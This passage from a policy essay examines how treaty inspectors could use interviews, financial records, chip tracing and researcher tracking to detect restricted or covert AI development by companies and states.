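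Interviews at such a company would be most useful for finding mistakes. The draft treaty allows research on specialised applications but restricts methods that greatly reduce the computing power needed to train general-purpose AI. A team working on medical software might discover such a method without realising it was restricted. An inspector who asked why the team's costs had fallen could learn about the method in a few minutes, and the team would have no reason to hide it.

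Scher also proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no restricted research is under way or planned. This requires little effort, and it would make an honest manager ask around before signing. He concedes it would not work against a highly competent violator, who could find five people willing to lie.

### A company that deceives its government

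Interviews have the best chance of exposing a secret project when a company is hiding it from a government that wants to find it. The company controls its logs and staff list, but the government can get tax records, bank transfers, electricity bills and records of chip purchases from other sources. Scher and Thiergart note that covert AI projects could leave a substantial financial trail. If these records show that a subsidiary with no product employs 20 researchers and pays for a data centre, inspectors know whom to interview and what to ask.

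The government can also offer immunity to junior staff and protect them from dismissal, but they may still worry that nobody will believe them. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post about companies that might automate AI research in secret, suggests that an insider would need copies of internal papers or a large amount of internal correspondence to be credible. An interviewee could tell inspectors where to find these documents instead of smuggling them out, and the inspectors could get a warrant before the company deleted anything.

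The post also argues that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. A company that understood this would keep the group small, and automation would help. Interviews would then work best early in a project, while the company still needed many people, or later if it had to build a large data centre.

### A state that runs the project

When the government runs the project, it can alter payroll and tax records, brief the witnesses and send its own observer to the interviews. It can also recruit people whom no company has declared. The 79% chance of a slip from interviewing everyone then means very little, because inspectors would be interviewing only the people the state has put on the list.

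A covert AI project could be large. Plan A is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for an agreement between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites the group's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. A reader's comment on AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes a related estimate that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. The comment puts the middle estimate at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The AI Futures Project says it is very uncertain about covert projects.

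A prohibited project that used many chips would need builders, electricians and guards, any of whom might talk, especially after leaving the country. Inspectors might also have time to find them, because a project with less computing power would progress more slowly. The AI Futures Project guesses that a tenfold cut in computing power for research would slow rapid AI progress about sixfold. But a state could limit what each worker knew, and a guard who believed the data centre served the tax authority would have nothing to report.

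Inspectors might do better to ask people outside the project which researchers have disappeared from the field. They could list leading researchers from papers and conference programmes, then ask former colleagues where each one works now. A state would find it harder to hide the technical staff of a project that needed rare skills. Baker and colleagues interviewed a hardware security specialist who estimated that the United States had 100 to 200 researchers in that field, and said that the few groups best at finding weaknesses all knew one another. If several members of such a small community stopped publishing and a ministry refused to say where they worked, inspectors would have a reason to ask to meet them. The state could still refuse, or coach the researchers to say they were working on a classified project unrelated to AI.
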